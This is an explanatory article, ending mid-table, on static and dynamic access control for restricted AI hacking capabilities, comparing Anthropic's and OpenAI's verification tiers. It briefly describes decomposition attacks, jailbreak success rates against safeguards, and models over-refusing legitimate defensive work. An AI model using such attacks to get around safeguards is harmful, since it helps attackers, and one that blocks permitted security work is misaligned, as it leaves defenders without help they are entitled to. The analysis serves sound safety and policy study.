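# Static and dynamic access control for restricted AI capabilities

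## What static and dynamic access control mean

A *restricted capability* is something an AI model can do that its developer makes available only to some users or under some conditions. The chief example in 2026 is advanced hacking. Security teams need this skill to find holes in their own systems, but criminals can also use it to break into other people's. *Access control*, an older term from computer security, refers to the rules and mechanisms that determine who can use a capability. In static access control, the developer sets permissions in advance and changes them only by hand. In dynamic access control, software works out each permission at the moment of use. Many systems mix the two.

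### One request, two senders

Suppose a hospital's security team learns of a flaw in the software that holds its patient records. Fixing it means taking the records offline for a night, so the team first wants to know whether an outsider could use the flaw. It asks an AI model to run an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) against a test copy of the system and report whether it works, which security workers call validating an exploit. A criminal who plans to extort the hospital sends the same request in the same words, because he also wants to know whether the exploit works before he uses it.

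This is a *dual-use request*, one that is equally useful to a defender and an attacker, and its text doesn't show which of them sent it. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, says that even approved defenders may still be refused when they try to confirm, in a controlled environment, that a vulnerability can be exploited. Much simpler requests are ambiguous in the same way. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could be the start of a repair or of an attack, and acknowledges that restrictions meant to prevent harm have caused friction for people working in good faith.

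The problem also arises in biology. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. The user could be an immunologist doing routine work or someone trying to build a virus that escapes the immune system. A safeguard that relies only on the text can refuse the immunologist (a *false block*) or answer the attacker (a *false pass*). Attackers can also combine false passes. In a decomposition attack, they break a request that any safeguard would refuse into a series of mundane questions, each of which gets an answer.

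Models trained to refuse harmful requests take into account what users say about themselves, and so do the separate filters that read requests and answers. Wybitul objects that users can make this context up. The criminal, for example, can claim to be a hospital team. Removing the dangerous knowledge from the model doesn't solve the problem, because the hospital loses it too. The remaining option is to use evidence from outside the conversation, such as an identity check, an employer's confirmation or a professional certificate.

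Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, takes much the same view when describing the safeguards on its model Fable 5. Authorised break-in tests look like malicious activity because they imitate it, and the difference is who is doing the work and under what authorisation. The company expected to block such actions on that model until it had better controls to limit access to known good actors. The hospital would therefore be blocked because the developer doesn't know who is asking. Verifying identity reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, because an employee can turn against the hospital and a thief can log in with the hospital's password.

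### The parts of an access decision

Computer security has standard terms for such decisions. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), a manual from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes the subject who asks, the object that needs protection, the operation the subject wants to perform on it, and the environment conditions, such as the time, the place or the current threat level. Put more plainly, these are the user, the resource, the task and the circumstances. In the hospital's case, the user is the security team's account, the resource is the model's hacking ability, and the task is to validate one exploit on the hospital's own test system. The circumstances might include whether an intrusion is under way and what the account did last week.

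Proving who the user is, or authentication, is a separate step. The hospital may establish its identity beyond doubt and still have no permission.

For a given resource, let u stand for the user, t for the task and L for an *allow list* of permitted pairs. The static rule is then:

permit(u, t) if and only if (u, t) is on L

The list L changes only by administrative review, and the system refuses anything not on it. All the judgement happens before a request arrives. Hu and colleagues describe the resource owner as weighing identity and context once, when deciding whether to add a name. The decision stands until a notice prompts the owner to review it. If no notice comes, people accumulate privileges they should have lost. For example, a contractor who left the hospital in March may still be on the list in September.

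The dynamic rule takes a third input:

permit(u, t, c), computed at the time of use

Here c represents the circumstances, such as incident status or recent conduct. A developer might permit a request if u is a verified defender, t concerns a system that u controls, and c includes an open incident or a scheduled test but no unresolved misuse alert on the account. The hospital could then send the same words on Tuesday and Friday and get different answers, even if no administrator changed anything in between.

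NIST makes the same distinction in its general catalogue of security controls, between static accounts with predefined privileges and decisions made at runtime. Its examples of runtime decisions include adjusting privileges automatically when people work outside their normal hours, when their jobs change, or when systems are in an emergency.

A dynamic rule must also specify who may supply c. If a message saying "we are under attack" is enough to set the incident status, the criminal will send that message. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of how to limit programs that act on a user's behalf, makes the general point that contextual information can inform a decision without granting authority. A document that an agent reads may contain useful facts, but that doesn't give it the power to approve anything. Likewise, a claim of emergency is a reason to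 check, but it permits access only if a source named in the rule confirms it.

### Roles, attributes and zero trust

Listing which tasks each user may perform soon becomes unmanageable, and NIST's documents describe two alternatives. One is role-based access control, in which an administrator gives privileges to a role and then assigns people to it. For example, managers can open one set of files and analysts another. When a new analyst arrives, the administrator assigns them the analyst role and doesn't have to change the permissions on any files.

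Roles work less well when permission depends on several facts at once, such as a person's location and whether she has had recent privacy training. Each combination needs its own role, so the number of roles grows quickly. Attribute-based access control checks the facts directly instead of bundling permissions into roles. In an example from Hu and colleagues, Nancy Smith is a nurse practitioner in the cardiology department, a folder is labeled "medical records of heart patients", and a rule lets all nurse practitioners in cardiology view such records. No one has to write a rule specifically for her, and if she moves to another department, her attribute changes and she loses that access.

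*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) extends the idea with "zero trust", the principle that a system should not trust a request merely because it comes from inside the organisation's network or because the same user passed an earlier check. Each grant of access lasts for one session, and the decision may take into account past behaviour, departures from usual patterns and reports of active attacks. The paper gives the example of a personnel officer who normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day. If the count suddenly passes 100, the system may send an alert, even though the officer is entitled to open each record.

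A rule that judges each request in isolation is faster, but Rose and colleagues warn that it can miss an attacker who uses a stolen password but stays within the account's permissions. A rule that keeps a history has some chance of noticing him, but it also has more ways to misjudge honest users. For example, a hospital team responding to an intrusion will be working at three in the morning and sending far more requests than usual, which is also what a stolen account looks like.

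### A difference of degree

Formally, a static rule is a dynamic rule that ignores c. Hu and colleagues similarly call access lists and roles in some ways special cases of attribute-based control, with lists using only the attribute of identity and roles only the attribute of role. Many designs fall between a bare list and a rule that recalculates everything at each request. For example, a list is slightly dynamic if its entries expire after 90 days or if an administrator reviews it every morning.

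Whether access control is static or dynamic doesn't determine how predictable it is. Under a published rule, for example, any verified hospital might gain exploit validation when a named public authority confirms an incident, and lose it 72 hours after the authority closes the case. The inputs change from hour to hour, yet a hospital can always tell whether it qualifies. By contrast, the keeper of a fixed list with no published criteria could add one applicant in a day, leave a similar one waiting for two months and explain neither decision. The list barely changes, but applicants can't predict whether or when they will be added. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) treats such arbitrariness as a real danger in running a list, and commits the company to clear, objective criteria, such as identity verification, to avoid deciding arbitrarily who gets access.

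Rose and colleagues distinguish two kinds of dynamic rule. One sets criteria, all of which the user must meet. The other adds up weighted evidence into a score and compares it with a threshold. A user can check whether she meets published criteria, but to work out her score she would need to know the weights, which may be proprietary, and the current value of every input. Hospitals and defence planners have both experimented with risk-scored access.

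Written categories also leave room for discretion. Anthropic's programme for approved security users has *access tiers*, levels of approval that each open a defined set of capabilities. It places "vulnerability triage and validation" in one tier and exploit development in a higher one. If the hospital team asks the model to validate a flaw, and the model must write working attack code to do so, a person or a classifier has to decide which tier the request needs.

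### Where a restriction can sit

The tiers just mentioned restrict access by account. The developer makes one decision about each user, and it applies to everything that user sends. This is simple to explain but coarse, because it treats the team's routine test and a rogue employee's attack the same way.

A restriction on the request applies to each message. It may be a *trained refusal*, in which the model has learned to decline, or a *safety classifier*, a separate model that reads messages and flags or blocks forbidden ones. On its own, this kind of restriction cannot distinguish between users who send identical words.

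Output restrictions check what the model has produced, which helps when an innocent-looking question would draw a dangerous answer. Wybitul proposes sorting outputs by risk category as the model writes them, checking whether the user holds the credential for that category, and stopping the answer if not. In clear cases, the system would refuse and name the missing credential. In doubtful cases, it might continue with closer logging and a further safety review before the user sees the answer. When the proposal appeared, nobody had tested its method of sorting outputs.

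Last, the developer can restrict the availability of the whole model, by never releasing it or by withdrawing it from everyone. Toh and Jain (2026) write in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that a company hosting a model on its own machines can monitor use, limit its rate, revoke access, update the safeguards, and discontinue the model. With an *open-weight model*, whose parameters anyone can download and run, the developer loses these powers over every downloaded copy. The other restrictions therefore depend on this one, because a developer can keep an allow list only for a model it still controls.

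These layers interact. Anthropic's tiers adjust the safeguards applied to a user's requests, so a decision about the account changes how the user's messages are handled. A user whose request is refused may be unable to tell whether the account, the wording of the request or the model's answer caused the refusal.

### Five measures

Comparing systems this varied takes common measures, and five serve for every case.

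*Time to grant* is the time from a user's request for a capability until it works. Under a dynamic rule, the last step may take less than a second, but time to grant also includes the enrolment and identity checks that come before it. NIST recognises that the normal approval process can be too slow in a crisis, and allows for emergency accounts whose activation may bypass it.

*Time to revoke* is how long a capability keeps working after someone discovers a reason to withdraw access. NIST requires organisations to disable the accounts of high-risk individuals within a set period of discovering the risk, but lets each organisation choose the period. Access can last much longer than that period suggests, because misuse may go on for weeks before anyone discovers it, and a user with an open session may keep the old privileges until it ends unless the system can cut them off at once.

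*False blocks* are legitimate requests or users that the system refuses. Their rate depends heavily on the denominator. Wybitul cites a figure that one set of classifiers wrongly refuses about 0.5% of queries, and estimates that even a crude rule requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. Both figures are shares of all traffic, and the second rule would affect most of a virologist's work queries. Some false blocks never appear in the request logs. For example, a qualified researcher may be unable to apply for access because her country does not issue the certificate that the developer requires.

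*False passes* are harmful requests or users that get through, including approved users who misuse their access and people who use stolen access. They are harder to count than false blocks because criminals don't report their successes, whereas a hospital that is refused will complain. If a safeguard's information is fixed, making it stricter usually reduces false passes but increases false blocks. Better information can reduce both. Wybitul identifies a case where legitimate users lose nothing. If the developer asks for verification only where it would otherwise have refused, an honest user can either accept the refusal as before or verify to gain access. The arrangement is worse for legitimate users when the developer requires verification for something that used to be open.

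The fifth measure is whether a user can *foresee the decision* from published rules and facts available to her. This matters most to those who must plan, such as a hospital deciding whether its emergency procedures can rely on a given model. Telling a user which credential she lacks helps her the next time, but not in the emergency itself. Publishing every rule also helps attackers, since one who knows that the alert comes at 100 records can stop at 90.

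## Anthropic's lists of approved security teams

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build complete working exploits without human help, and restricted it to members of a new programme, Project Glasswing. Anthropic named eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Nolan (2026) reported on launch day, in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*, that the aim was to let these organisations prepare their defences.

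In June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any of their code could be catastrophic, and for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. An attack on a single hospital would affect far fewer, and a hospital could benefit from Glasswing only through the patches its suppliers wrote.

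### Why defenders come first

The argument for such a list is that it gives defenders a head start. Attackers will sooner or later get models with the same skills, through a careless developer, theft or an open-weight release. If defenders have the skills some months earlier, they can find and repair flaws that attackers would otherwise have found first. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes this as giving defenders "a window of time". Because the advantage is temporary, its value depends on how long it lasts and how much defenders repair in that time.

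The general strategy is called differential access. A developer first rates the model's hacking skills, on a scale that might run from a technical amateur to a well-resourced state, and uses the highest rating if the skills are uneven. It then rates possible users on whether they can use the model securely and how much harm would follow if someone broke into their systems. The developer should give weak capabilities to as many defenders as possible, release stronger ones in tiers, and limit the most dangerous to a few chosen defenders. Those few should still get access because an attacker may steal or build the capability anyway, and defenders would otherwise have to respond without ever having worked with it.

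This strategy disadvantages the organisations that attackers hit most easily. Schools, water utilities and hospitals often lack the staff to use a powerful model or to guard it, so they do poorly on the first criterion however much they need help. The usual answer is to start with defenders whose repairs protect others. When the maker of an operating system fixes a flaw, every hospital that installs the update benefits. Glasswing's membership fits this approach well, but the approach doesn't help a hospital whose weak point is its own badly configured server.

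The approved teams' head start lasted about five months. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, and by September the Chinese company Zhipu AI had one, GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model can also build exploits from start to finish, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. Because GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model, an allow list can't control who uses copies of it.

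The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports Anthropic's figure of at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities that defenders found between April and July, based on a survey of only some of the partners. Repair is harder to measure and looks much slower. Fewer than half of the surveyed partners disclosed how many flaws they had patched, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. Todd also cites Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck, who counted entries in Anthropic's public ledger of disclosed flaws. Of 26,153 findings that Anthropic had reported, 2,736 had reached the ledger and 202 were marked "fixed". The ledger and the survey cover different findings, so their figures can't be combined into a repair rate. But GLM-5.3 users could also look for any flaw that remained open in September,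 and Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in October that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

By Garrity's count, attackers have exploited only two of 300 vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic or Glasswing. VulnCheck found a similarly low rate for AI-discovered flaws in general, about the same as for flaws that people find, so the low rate shouldn't be attributed to the head start.

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) raised a separate worry about the power of AI companies. Security companies used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure. Now they also compete on access to models, which the AI companies help decide. A firm on the list has an advantage over an equally competent firm that is still waiting to join it.

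### A single level of approval

Glasswing did not help ordinary security workers whose requests the public models refused, so Anthropic opened the Cyber Verification Program for them in mid-April. The program covered the general-purpose Opus and Sonnet models but not Mythos. Through the first application form, *Cyber Use Case*, anyone whose legitimate work had been blocked could ask Anthropic to adjust the safeguards.

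The programme had one level, which gave approved users access to some restricted work but not all of it. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* uses the term "prohibited use" for activities with almost no defensive purpose, such as writing ransomware or copying out data in bulk. Approval didn't give users access to these. The safeguards also blocked "high-risk dual use" by default, which included exploiting vulnerabilities and building offensive tools, but they allowed approved users to do this work.

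Anthropic aimed to decide within two business days, and some applicants waited less. One researcher reported in the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) being blocked in the morning and approved that afternoon. The newsletter describes the system as "capability-blind at first contact" and "identity-aware after verification".

In *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email to a successful applicant on 2 September, Anthropic lifts the default blocks on dual-use work for one numbered organisation account, and only for the uses the applicant had described. In the notation of the static rule, this grant adds a pair (u, t) to the list. The account number fixes u exactly, but t is less firmly fixed because a classifier can't determine whether a particular penetration test belongs to the work described in the application. Anthropic therefore relies on monitoring to enforce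 t, and reserves the right to narrow or revoke the adjustment if the activity goes beyond the described uses.

### Three tiers since October

On 6 October 2026 Anthropic merged the two programmes. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that its public models have conservative safeguards that block most security work, but that defenders need the strongest tools. The new programme has three access tiers, and each includes the Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. A small security team can now apply for a class of model that only Glasswing's partners had in April.

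Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the help page that sets out the rules, had these terms in early December:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it opens | Incident response, malware analysis, building detection tools, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised break-in tests, imitating real attackers, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
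| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, at present longer | None |

The hospital team that wants to validate an exploit belongs in the first column. Todd mentions regional hospitals, municipal utilities, independent researchers and volunteer open-source maintainers among the intended applicants. The team would verify the hospital's identity, describe its work, confirm it has basic account security and accept the terms. Anyone on a paid plan can apply, but an individual's approval covers only that person.

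Red Team Access is for people whose main job is attacking systems with the owner's permission. Anthropic requires proof beyond the applicant's own account of itself, and the proof it accepts varies by applicant. An established testing firm needs only one item in its own name, such as a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for a flaw in the CVE list, the public register of known vulnerabilities. A smaller firm without such an item can instead show that it has been registered for at least a year, that it publicly offers testing, that at least two of its testers hold offensive-security certificates, and that it has had a client in the last 12 months. This second route is fairer to good young firms, which may have no accreditation, though it still excludes firms in their first year.

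Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and interbank payment networks by attacking them. Applicants must show that they have authority to test such systems and list what they can't do with Red Team Access. Running a power grid is not enough by itself to qualify a company. Anthropic reviews every applicant with the US government, so it gives no target date. Glasswing's members moved into this tier without new approval for current models.

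Some activity is forbidden in all three tiers: mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference, and any request that states a malicious purpose. For example, a Specialized user may test whether an attacker could get into a power grid's controls, but may not cause a blackout. The ban on requests that state a malicious purpose does not catch attackers who hide it.

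Anthropic tested how well the tiers separate offensive work by running Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attack tasks. The Hacker News reports that the safeguards stopped every task at the first prompt for a user without approval, 46 of 50 under Defense Access, and none under Red Team Access. With Red Team Access, the model completed 34 of the 50 tasks, as many as it did without safeguards. Because all the tasks were attacks, the test doesn't measure how often Defense Access blocks the incident response and malware analysis it is meant to allow.

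Whether an applicant can predict the decision depends on the tier. The evidence lists are public and fairly exact, but Anthropic warns that meeting one doesn't guarantee approval. The version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* that accompanied the October launch gives some of the reasons. Anthropic also considers the legal environment an organisation works in, the risk that someone could force it to hand over its access, and whether its customers are mainly military, intelligence or law-enforcement bodies. An applicant has no way to look up how Anthropic rates its country's legal system, though it can check whether its own certificate is current.

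The targets have also changed, from two business days under the single-level programme to seven for every tier at the October launch, and then to two days or two weeks on the current page. A hospital that wrote "two days" into its emergency plan in July would have had the wrong figure in October, although the two-day target had returned by December.

### From application to first use

A large bank might have an in-house red team of 70 people who attack its systems to find weaknesses. If the team wants the model to write exploits, it needs Red Team Access.

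One of the bank's account administrators submits a single application for the whole organisation. She must apply from the account the team will use, because approval doesn't carry over to the bank's other accounts. A chat account and a developer account count as separate organisations. She gives the bank's legal name, address and registration number, and proves her identity with a physical photo ID. She may also have to take a live selfie.

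The bank next provides evidence that it has a security programme. This can be the cybersecurity section of its annual report, a current certificate under a recognised standard, or a bug bounty programme that has run for at least a year. It names the team, its lead and its rough headcount, and confirms that someone with authority over the target systems approves each test beforehand. It also needs to show competence through testers' certificates, published research, or a redacted internal test report. If the bank counts as a critical infrastructure operator, it provides its entry in the sector's registry. Finally, it attests to security controls including background checks, company-managed devices and rules on login keys.

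The administrator can't edit the application after sending it. If the bank qualifies for Defense Access, it gets that tier while the rest is still under review. A refused applicant can reapply after seven days, and Anthropic advises doing so when the applicant has stronger evidence.

After approval, the administrator still has to assign the grant before the testers have access. In Claude Console, the product for developers, she attaches it to a workspace, a separate area within the bank's account with its own members. She can't use the default workspace, because that would give everyone access. In Claude Enterprise, she attaches the grant to a custom role and gives that role to the testers. Only people on the team named in the application may have access. If the bank uses the Mythos models through a cloud provider, they become available about five business days after approval. Time to grant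 for this team is therefore two weeks at best, and more likely three or longer, and nearly all of that time passes before anyone sends a request.

Every administrator of the bank's Console account takes up a seat under the cap, whether or not she uses the model, so 70 testers and five administrators bring the bank to its limit of 75. If someone appoints a sixth administrator, every workspace loses its access under the programme until the number comes down. The rule makes sense as protection against a list that grows unnoticed, but its effect is out of proportion to the mistake, since a routine change in the IT department could stop 70 people in the middle of a test. The bank can avoid the suspension by keeping a few seats free, because it knows the rule in advance and can see the seat count in the Console.

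### Working for oneself and for clients

Approval also depends on whose systems the user is working on. By default it covers internal use, which means an organisation's own code, products and infrastructure. Independent bug hunting counts as internal as long as the hunter isn't doing it for a client. Anything for customers is external use and needs a second approval for each service or product, with a target turnaround of about one week.

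Anthropic sorts external uses by how much access the customer has to the model. In a managed service, the approved firm's staff operate Claude and review the finished report or repaired code before handing it over. The customer never writes a prompt or sees the raw output. A "constrained" product lets customers use a tool built on the model but not direct the model, and Anthropic accepts these products only for defensive work and with data retention enabled. It doesn't yet accept applications for products in which customers can prompt the model. A firm that serves customers without approval can lose its place in the programme.

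Without the managed-service rule, a testing firm with 75 approved users could sell prompting access to a thousand clients, none of whom Anthropic had checked. Under the rule, the firm can give those clients the results, but only the 75 approved users can prompt the model.

The rule makes things harder for the hospital if it relies on an outside testing firm. Anthropic tells such organisations to have the firm apply, and the firm needs its own tier and approval for client work. If the hospital calls in a new firm on the night of an intrusion, it can't lend the firm its access, and the firm's two reviews would not finish that night even if both went ideally.

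### Findings without the model

The same reasoning allows access without approval of the user's security credentials. Anthropic argued in August that the risk is highest when a user has direct access to a model and can steer it towards harm. The risk is much lower if the user can only receive a particular output, such as a patch or a security alert. The user's identity then matters less, because the product itself limits what the user can do.

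Claude Security lets a customer on an Enterprise plan choose a body of its own code for Mythos 5 to scan in the background. The customer gets back a list of findings, each with a weakness category, severity and confidence ratings, and a suggested fix. A person has to approve every patch. The scan doesn't give the customer access to Mythos anywhere else, so a customer who wants to discuss a repair with a model uses whichever models it already has. Anthropic is also working with security vendors to put Mythos inside their products on similar terms. OSS Scanner, which Anthropic launched in October, gives open-source projects regular free scans.

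Few arrangements grant access faster, since an administrator only has to switch the tool on, but this one covers a narrower range of tasks. Claude Security examines source code that the customer owns. If the hospital bought its records software from a vendor, it probably has no source code to scan, and a list of findings would not show whether an outsider could currently exploit the copy running on its servers. The arrangement's safety also depends on customers scanning only code they own, because an attacker could use a list of flaws in someone else's code.

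### What can change after approval

The programme is mainly static, but three parts of it respond to events.

The automatic suspension at the user cap is one of them, and monitoring is another. Members must let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse, and by default people must be able to review what the automated systems flag. Organisations whose contracts forbade retention, including some with the strictest confidentiality duties, couldn't join in April. Organisations that hold an exemption for the Fable or Mythos models can now take part without retention for internal work, and Anthropic plans a version in which eligible members keep the data on cloud systems they control.

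Anthropic may review, narrow or withdraw access at any time, in its sole discretion, if it sees activity that violates its policies. Narrowing is useful because it lets the company remove access to exploit writing while leaving malware analysis in place. Members can tell from the usage policy why they might lose access, but not when. The rules set targets for granting access but none for withdrawing it or for hearing a member who thinks the withdrawal was a mistake. Vetting an organisation also doesn't determine who uses its access, and unauthorised people reached Mythos Preview through a contractor.

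### Blocks that approval doesn't lift

Anthropic has said from early on that the programme makes mistakes. In July it said it expected to turn down some eligible applicants and to keep blocking some legitimate work by approved ones. The September approval email repeats the second warning and links to a form for reporting suspected errors, and staff review each reported block. Under the December rules, members should still expect some refusals and classifier blocks on work that their tier allows. Anthropic gives no error rate in any of these statements, so a team can't judge from them how often to expect a false block.

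A member can be blocked even when the list is correct if an administrator has not assigned them the grant, they are in the wrong workspace, or the work falls outside their tier. Anthropic tells blocked members to check for these problems first.

Other blocks come from what the classifier reads. In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, the German security researcher Sebastian van de Meer (2026) described how Opus 5.5 stopped mid-session in September, although he intended no offensive security work, and a weaker model, Opus 4.8, took over. The same thing had happened several times while he was tracing a crash in the FreeBSD operating system. He attributes the blocks to classifiers that examine everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger one. According to the on-screen notice, the new model's stronger safeguards could flag work unrelated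 to security. He applied for approval and, despite the interruptions, thinks the restriction is right.

Applicants can also be wrongly blocked before anyone has assessed them. In June a team building security applications complained in *Cyber blocks*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, that most of its prompts to Opus 4.8 failed. Anthropic's form sent the team to Cursor to apply, but Cursor had no application process. A reply said Cursor was working on one and would offer it to enterprise customers first. Under the present rules, users can request an enrolment link from the platform. Most customers of Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that hosts Claude, still can't join. Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of flagged requests, so for now even well-qualified customers need a data-retention exemption.

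## OpenAI's tiers of trusted access

OpenAI started with an identity check that individuals could pass on their own, whereas Anthropic started with a short list of organisations. In February 2026 OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model whose safeguards it expected to interrupt some legitimate security work. Users who verified their identity would face fewer interruptions. According to Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, the user photographs a government ID and a company called Persona processes the picture. Security teams that wanted a more permissive model had to ask to join an invitation-only programme.

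This kind of grant specifies who gets access but hardly limits what they can do with it. OpenAI relied instead on its usage policies, which still banned data theft, malware and unauthorised testing, and on automated monitors that looked for signs of these activities.

OpenAI added further tiers in April, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It planned to extend the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and it offered the highest tiers GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its general model trained to refuse fewer security tasks. The model could also examine compiled software without the source code, which would help the hospital if it has no source code for its records software. But OpenAI first gave access to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers, and Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* reported that the company expected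 the vetting to take time.

GPT-5.5-Cyber followed on 7 May, in a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), the company trained it mainly to refuse less, and did not expect it to beat the ordinary GPT-5.5 on every test. OpenAI also tightened its account security rules, which makes sense because a stolen login is more useful to a thief when the model refuses less. From June, individuals with access to the most permissive models had to turn on the company's advanced account protection. Organisations could instead attest that their staff used phishing-resistant logins.

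### One vulnerability at three levels of access

In its May announcement, OpenAI compares what each level allows. It first asked GPT-5.5 for a working exploit, with instructions, for a published vulnerability in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. Under the default safeguards, either the system flagged the chat and pointed the user to Trusted Access, or the model declined and offered defensive help, such as a way to check for affected versions. For a user with Trusted Access, the same model wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on.

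OpenAI then asked the models to test the exploit on a live system at a given address. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access refused and offered a plan for checking systems that the user's own organisation ran. GPT-5.5-Cyber built the attack and showed that it worked against a local test server.

The lower level of approval therefore extended the help from advice to demonstrating an exploit in a laboratory, and the upper level extended it towards live systems. The hospital team, which wants to try an exploit on a test copy of its records software, would probably have needed only the lower level if the flaw was already public. OpenAI chose these examples itself, so they show where it meant to draw the boundaries but not how often the models stayed within them.

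OpenAI's written terms were less clear on the hospital's case. In June its help page put "vulnerability triaging and validation" at the lower level and "exploit validation" among the offensive tests that call for GPT-5.5-Cyber, though for the hospital these are the same job. Anthropic now puts confirming vulnerabilities in its lowest tier, so a team that uses both companies' models can't assume that the same request needs the same level of approval.

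### What the August figures measure

On 10 August OpenAI divided the programme, by then part of its Daybreak product line, into two tiers, described in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general-purpose models without the system-level safeguards that screen requests for misuse. Its main model at the time was GPT-5.6 Sol, which went only to 20 government-approved partners in June, according to The Next Web. Daybreak Red gives access to models trained for security work, including the new GPT-5.6-Cyber.

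OpenAI measured the difference with an internal test, the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate. OpenAI sent each model requests for advanced work, such as chaining exploits, bypassing a login or gaining higher privileges on a system, and counted how often the model complied.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
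| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Every model ran at its highest publicly available reasoning level. The announcement doesn't give the number of requests or the rule for counting one as completed. In a test of a few hundred requests, the half-point difference between the first two rows would amount to one or two requests.

The gap is so small because GPT-5.6 Sol answers a request only if the system-level safeguards let it through and the model doesn't refuse it. Daybreak Blue removes the first condition, but the model alone still refused 98% of these requests, so hardly any more of them succeeded. This doesn't show that the system-level safeguards are weak, because they might have blocked nearly all the same requests on their own, and the test can't detect a block that duplicates a refusal. The safeguards may also matter much more for the routine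 defensive work that Blue is meant for, which this test leaves out.

For advanced work, an approval that only switches off the filters gives the user very little, so OpenAI trained a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to refuse less. It scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding vulnerabilities and reporting them, which OpenAI thinks is because it sometimes writes shorter, less detailed reports. Sol also did better on a hard test of exploit development under the standard limits. A team with Red approval may well want both models, since GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses less and Sol does some of the work better.

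Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models, and OpenAI acknowledges that researchers had complained of persistent refusals. In the test, GPT-5.5-Cyber refused more than four in ten requests, even though OpenAI reserved it for people it had already vetted.

Not all of those refusals were false blocks, and the 95% figure doesn't measure how good the decisions were. In one of OpenAI's published samples, the user asks for a tool that gets past a Mac's password prompts and reads a browser's stored login data, without giving a reason. GPT-5.6-Cyber answered, while GPT-5.5-Cyber refused, as did GPT-5.6 Sol both with and without its system-level safeguards. The request is dual-use, and a completion rate counts an answer the same way regardless of who asked.

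### Astra and the current terms

OpenAI tightened access again with its next major model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the model had reached the Critical level of the company's risk framework. Given the right tools, it could find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to open advanced security work first to a small group of testers, then to Daybreak Blue users. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported at the September launch that the model allowed defensive tasks such as secure code review but blocked exploit creation. OpenAI also staggered the general release. Users were frustrated, and chief executive Sam Altman apologised, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*.

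Astra's safeguards are partly dynamic. If OpenAI assesses an account as higher risk, the model refuses a wider range of its requests, and the monitoring systems take in more context. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes this adjustment as trained into the model, so a trained refusal can depend on the account's assessed risk as well as the request. Neither document explains what raises an account's risk, so a user whose requests start to fail can't tell whether a higher risk assessment is the reason.

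The stricter training seems to have reduced false passes. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, prompts designed to talk a model out of its rules, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In return, OpenAI expected more false blocks than it ultimately wants, including some on long-running tasks and on work with no direct connection to security. If the monitor for unauthorised model actions pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may be able to review the action and continue. If the task is running through the API, the interface that connects the model to other software, it stops, so a hospital that had built Astra into an automatic overnight check might not find out until morning.

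By late November OpenAI's help page gave these terms:

| Model | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
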